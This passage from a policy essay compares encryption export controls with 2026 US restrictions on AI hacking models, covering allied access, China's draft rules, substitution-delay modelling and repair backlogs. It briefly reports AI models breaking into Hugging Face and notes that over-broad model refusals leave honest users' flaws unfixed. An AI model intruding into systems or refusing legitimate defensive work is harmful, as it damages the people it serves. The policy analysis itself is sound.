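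The biggest difference is that AI developers are less free to refuse the government than cryptographers were. If a cryptographer ignored the NSA and published a paper, the agency could not get it back. A hosted model is available only while its developer keeps it running, so the government can order the developer to stop at any time. Anthropic had worked with the government before releasing Fable 5, but the Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after its release. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

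The Center for American Progress therefore called the framework a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. This goes a little too far, because officials have not said that a company must pass the review before releasing a model, and OpenAI already had its own reasons for releasing some models gradually. But a company deciding whether to refuse would have to consider what happened to Anthropic. The Center wants Congress to let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

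Anthropic asked for something similar on the night of the shutdown. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Effects on allies and defenders

Woodward and Rogoyski observed that customers in allied countries who lost access to Fable 5 had no contractual right to compensation. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

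Replacing American models would be difficult. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of building the most advanced models grows two to three and a half times each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. They think most countries could realistically run models on their own computers, but not train new ones as quickly as the leaders. They also think the danger to national defences is more a future problem than a present one, because most successful intruders still exploit basic mistakes such as failing to install updates.

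Foreign developers used the order to advertise their models. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised customers access without borders. Japan's Sakana AI promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats these releases as evidence that restricting American models pushes customers towards foreign ones.

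Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order affected how Z.ai sold the model more than whether it existed. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. By 2026, they made up about 61% of usage among its top models. The order had been in force for less than three weeks when Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote, so most of that growth must have had other causes, such as lower prices. The growth is better evidence that customers had alternatives.

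The order could also have damaged American AI research if it had lasted. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad, and conclude that the ban locked most of these companies' engineers out of their own models. That overstates the number, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign. But locking out even a smaller share would have made it hard for a company to improve the model or repair its safeguards.

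Defenders also lost access to tools. Some of Glasswing's American members could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still asking the government to let it restore access for the others, including its foreign partners. Attackers using open-weight models were unaffected. Two weeks was probably too short to leave many extra flaws unrepaired, because maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. The loss of confidence may matter more, since a hospital or power company has less reason to build its security around a model it could lose overnight.

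### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to set up restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, the kind of access that Lutnick's letter blocked.

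It also exempts technology already made public through research papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Models like Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded would probably remain available, but Beijing could gain more influence over future releases. China's commerce ministry said companies could still export most AI technology freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

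## Which lessons carry over from cryptography to AI

*From PGP to Mythos* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), published a week after the June 2026 export order, called the order the first real test of whether the US government could contain advanced AI with export controls. It said the government's earlier attempts to contain encryption and spyware had brought "very uneven results". Other commentators have predicted that AI controls will fail for the same reasons the encryption controls did.

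### The case for expecting failure

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them as easily as PGP, and foreign developers can serve the customers whom American companies turn away. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) concedes that export restrictions "can work, for a while". But they encourage buyers to find other suppliers, who tend to keep the business after the restrictions end. Jamison thinks AI companies are especially vulnerable because they use customer feedback to improve their models. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) similarly argues that the government could not easily sustain the June order while customers could get comparable abilities elsewhere.

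Critics also expect restrictions to hurt defenders most. The security company Corgea wrote that restrictions bind law-abiding people first. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that people who lose access to a monitored service move to an unmonitored one. As evidence, Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. Most of those employees probably wanted help with ordinary office work, so the survey is weak evidence about hackers.

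Computer security researchers have their own reasons to distrust secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) points out that hiding a flawed system leaves the flaw in place for someone else to find. The paper accepts that secrecy can slow an attacker down, but warns against relying on it. It also doesn't recommend publishing everything at once. Researchers normally tell a program's maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a delay.

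Some people who make the comparison also admit its limits. Corgea grants that a restriction on a hosted model is easier to enforce than any restriction on published mathematics, because a company can switch the model off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers can't control weights after publishing them.

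### A page of mathematics and a warehouse of chips

RSA can be described on a page, and a competent programmer could write a working version from the published description. Nobody could rebuild Mythos from a description alone, because training a leading model takes thousands of fast chips for months. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore limit who trains the best models, a kind of control no government had over research on prime numbers.

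Chip controls have also been only partly effective. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite the controls. Jamison wrote that a Chinese model released in June 2026 might match Mythos at hacking, and that its developer had reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. It is doubtful that the model matched Mythos, because a month later Kimi K3 beat the previous best open-weight model and still trailed the leading closed models by a wide margin.

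The difference between a model and a cipher shrinks after the model is trained. Running Kimi K3 still takes a lot of equipment (Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips), but smaller models need far less. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), would cost about $85 at advertised prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

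The price of running an AI model at a given level of ability also falls much faster than the cost of searching for a key, which Blaze and colleagues expected to halve every 18 months. Epoch AI found that this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A restriction that relies on the cost of using a model will therefore weaken much sooner than the 40-bit limit did. The high cost of training restricts access to the newest abilities only.

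### A service that the government can switch off

Nobody could recall PGP once people had downloaded it. By contrast, two of the most capable American models went dark worldwide for 18 days in June, as Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes. With one secret letter, the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally", in the words of Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

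This makes controls on hosted models more effective than controls on encryption software, but also makes mistakes more damaging. Under the 40-bit limit, Americans could still install a browser with stronger encryption if they took the trouble, whereas Anthropic's American customers had no way to keep using Fable in June 2026.

The safeguards on a hosted model can also block defenders who rely on it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on hosted models blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team completed the reconstruction with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, but advised defenders to have a model ready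 that they can run themselves.

The government has no comparable way to cut off access to open-weight models. It could require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights, but that would resemble the licensing rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. An American licence requirement also wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

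### Harm to other people

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. When a German bank gave its customers 128-bit keys, no other bank became less safe. The keys mainly hindered agencies and police forces that wanted to read the messages. A model that writes exploits can harm people who never use it, so the public has a stronger reason to accept limits on it than it had to accept browsers with weak encryption.

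The NSA benefited from every month that a foreign ministry kept using a poor cipher, even if nothing else changed. Delaying the spread of a hacking model by a month, however, does little good unless defenders use the time to repair software. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that the June controls ignored the larger problem of unsafe software. It expects automated searches for flaws to improve cybersecurity immensely and wants the government to require the use of AI tools.

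Export-grade encryption showed that a restriction aimed at adversaries can also weaken honest users' security. This lesson carries over directly to AI, because a model that refuses to look for flaws in code for anyone leaves those flaws in its honest users' code.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* offers a way to judge whether publishing a piece of research will help attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from publication if they can't use the knowledge, or if they would have discovered it themselves or got it from one another anyway. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. Publishing a ready-made tool extends this zone to people with hardly any skill.

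How much defenders benefit depends on the same considerations, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it spreads. A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the repair automatically. Flaws in door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the hole in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

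Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publication would do net harm more often in AI than in computer security. They were thinking largely of fake text and voices, which exploit habits nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Hacking with AI targets software, which can be repaired, so it needs a separate assessment. The table applies their framework to the attack IBM kept secret and to publishing the weights of Mythos Preview.

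| | Differential cryptanalysis in 1974 | Mythos Preview's exploit-writing in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Unknown for foreign agencies; academics took until 1990 | Probably, within about a year |
| Could they use it? | Only experts who could feed chosen messages to the target's machine | Many could, because the model does most of the work |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Few cipher designers outside IBM did | Approved partners did; most others had to wait |
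| Does a solution exist? | Yes, a better-designed cipher | Yes, a repair for each flaw |
| How easily does it spread? | Slowly, because cipher machines stay in use for decades | Slowly, because a few maintainers face thousands of flaws |

Publishing the attack IBM found in 1974 would probably have helped civilian users. DES already resisted it, few criminals could have carried it out, and the designers of later ciphers such as FEAL could have avoided the weakness. But foreign governments would have improved their ciphers too, which the NSA counted as a loss. The framework works best when everyone agrees on who the attackers are, but the NSA was itself attacking some ciphers while defending others.

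The framework supports withholding Mythos Preview's weights at first, because publishing them would have let many people write exploits for software flaws long before maintainers could repair them. It also supports publishing the details of a single flaw once its maintainer has fixed it, since other programmers can learn from them.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want each researcher to ask which decision he or she would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for a community that can agree on a rule, but an American official has to plan for Chinese developers who have not agreed to one.

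### A model of who gets delayed

Restricting a model delays both attackers and defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares the two delays mathematically. If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers might steal it, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign rival. Ordinary defenders also look for a substitute but have fewer ways to get one.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment, that the groups' searches are independent, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λt). In the basic version, publishing the weights gives everyone the ability immediately.

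Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, attackers have a 61% chance of having the ability through a substitute, and defenders have a 50% chance. Publication at the start would have raised both chances to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. The main result is that restriction gives attackers more time with the ability than defenders whenever attackers find substitutes faster.

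This does not mean that developers should publish. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, publication helps attackers more. When attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 82 points for attackers after a year and 22 for defenders. The ability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. If it is five times as useful, publication can help attackers more even when they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders. Petty criminals, who might never find a substitute, gain the whole ability from publication. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

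Commey also ranked four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions that included these other harms and benefits. Publishing weights with safeguards came first in 44% of the combinations, and giving selected defenders a head start before publication came first in 31%. Permanent restriction came first in 18%, and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey included, so they are not probabilities. Permanent restriction's share rose to 32% with a wider range of assumptions and fell to 8% with a narrower one.

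Nobody has measured how quickly real attackers and defenders find substitutes. The assumption that the two groups search independently also fits open-weight models poorly, since a release like Kimi K3 reaches both on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the search model excludes such shared events. After such a release, the advantage goes to whichever group can use it sooner.

### What a few months are worth

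The flaws in Anthropic's public ledger can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay helps. VulnCheck counted 5,083 flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 217 by November. If that took the seven months since Project Glasswing began, they fixed about 31 a month. The estimate assumes that all the flaws were known at the start, that repairs continue at a steady pace, and that attackers could find every remaining flaw as soon as they had an equally good model.

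The table shows how many flaws would still be open at that point. The lead times of four and seven months come from AISI's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models. The 12-month lead is the upper end of Anthropic's forecast for its competitors. The two faster repair rates are assumptions.

| Repairs per month | Open after 4 months | Open after 7 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
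| 31 (estimated from the ledger) | 4,959 | 4,866 | 4,711 |
| 155 (assumed) | 4,463 | 3,998 | 3,223 |
| 310 (assumed) | 3,843 | 2,913 | 1,363 |

At the current pace, extending the lead from seven months to 12 would let maintainers fix another 155 flaws. Working ten times as fast, with no extra lead time, would let them fix another 1,953. To finish within seven months, they would have to fix 726 flaws a month, more than 23 times as many as they do now.

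The starting number of flaws also matters. With half as many, the current pace would still leave about 2,325, or 91%, open after seven months. If attackers could find only a quarter of the flaws, a seven-month delay would keep them from using about 54, assuming maintainers choose repairs at random. Maintainers who fix the most dangerous flaws first would do better.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes a repair before attackers find a substitute or the developer publishes the model. If defenders complete repairs at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the developer publishes after τ years, the chance is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)). If repairs take about five months on average, attackers take 13 months on average, and the developer waits a year, the chance is 70%. If repairs take two years on average, attackers take three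 months, and the developer still waits a year, the chance is 11%, and never publishing the model would barely improve it.

Giving maintainers more money and staff would therefore probably help more than a longer restriction. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of flaws, but according to Commey it gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

### Whether voluntary review suits AI developers

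In 1982, Wallerstein thought voluntary review of cryptography papers depended on having a small group of researchers, a reviewer who understood their work, and few difficult cases. The leading American AI developers are an even smaller group, a handful of companies that each release a few major versions of their models a year, compared with almost 100 cryptography papers. But these companies are commercial rivals, and the government's review excludes open-weight developers.

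Government testers have expertise, as AISI showed when it tested Fable 5's safeguards. But the dispute over Amazon's findings showed that officials were less able to judge how much a bypass mattered.

Of Wallerstein's conditions, AI fits the last one least well. The NSA objected to about one cryptography paper in 20, but almost every leading new AI model could be a difficult case because hacking ability now comes with general improvements in AI, as Opus 5.5 showed.

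The NSA is also considering new limits on cryptography research itself. In December 2026, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. The rules the NSA was considering would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory.

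This review would have an expert reviewer and a small group of companies, but it would go much further than the one in the 1980s, when the NSA read finished papers and objected to a few. The companies have now reportedly stopped a whole line of research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about codebreaking. Castro (2026) replied in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack.

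Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports keeping the details of a serious attack secret for a time, because replacing a cipher takes years. It supports stopping the search for attacks less strongly, since nobody can replace a cipher in time without knowing it is weak. The NSA also has a conflict of interest as a reviewer. Castro recalls that leaks in 2013 revealed its secret influence on a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST then withdrew. A pause also binds only those who agree to it, and the headline of Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

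Vermeer argues that the earlier consensus on cryptography collapsed partly because the government failed to keep talking to companies, which felt excluded from its decisions. The framework for reviewing AI models is unpublished, so the small developers who have not seen it may also feel excluded, and consensus with them may break down in the same way.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons and genetic engineering

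Encryption may be the wrong precedent for some kinds of AI. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer argues that the best precedent depends on how dangerous a technology is, how much it costs to develop, and whether it needs physical resources that inspectors can control.

Nuclear weapons are dangerous and expensive, and they require uranium or plutonium. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired them, but only ten have done so. The United States failed to keep the knowledge to itself, and later efforts to limit their spread focused on materials, tests and missiles. Vermeer thinks a similar system might suit AI if dangerous models need scarce equipment and governments agree on the risk. An international agency could share the benefits with countries that chose not to build such models.

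Vermeer prefers genetic engineering as the example for AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. They worried that altered microbes might spread cancer and voluntarily stopped some experiments. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions. Vermeer attributes their success to a small community that agreed on the risks and mainly discussed technical safety questions.

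That kind of agreement is hard to repeat. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. The work violated Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known about it without stopping it. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

Vermeer concludes from the history of encryption that governments should avoid depending on control over copies of software and avoid policies that set national security against the economy. He also notes that encryption probably posed a smaller danger than people fear from AI, so the failure of encryption controls does not show that governments should leave AI alone.

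Hacking models move from one of Vermeer's categories to another. Training the best one takes enormous numbers of chips, which governments can try to control as they control nuclear materials. About six months later, an open-weight developer may publish a model with similar abilities, and governments then face the problem they had with PGP.
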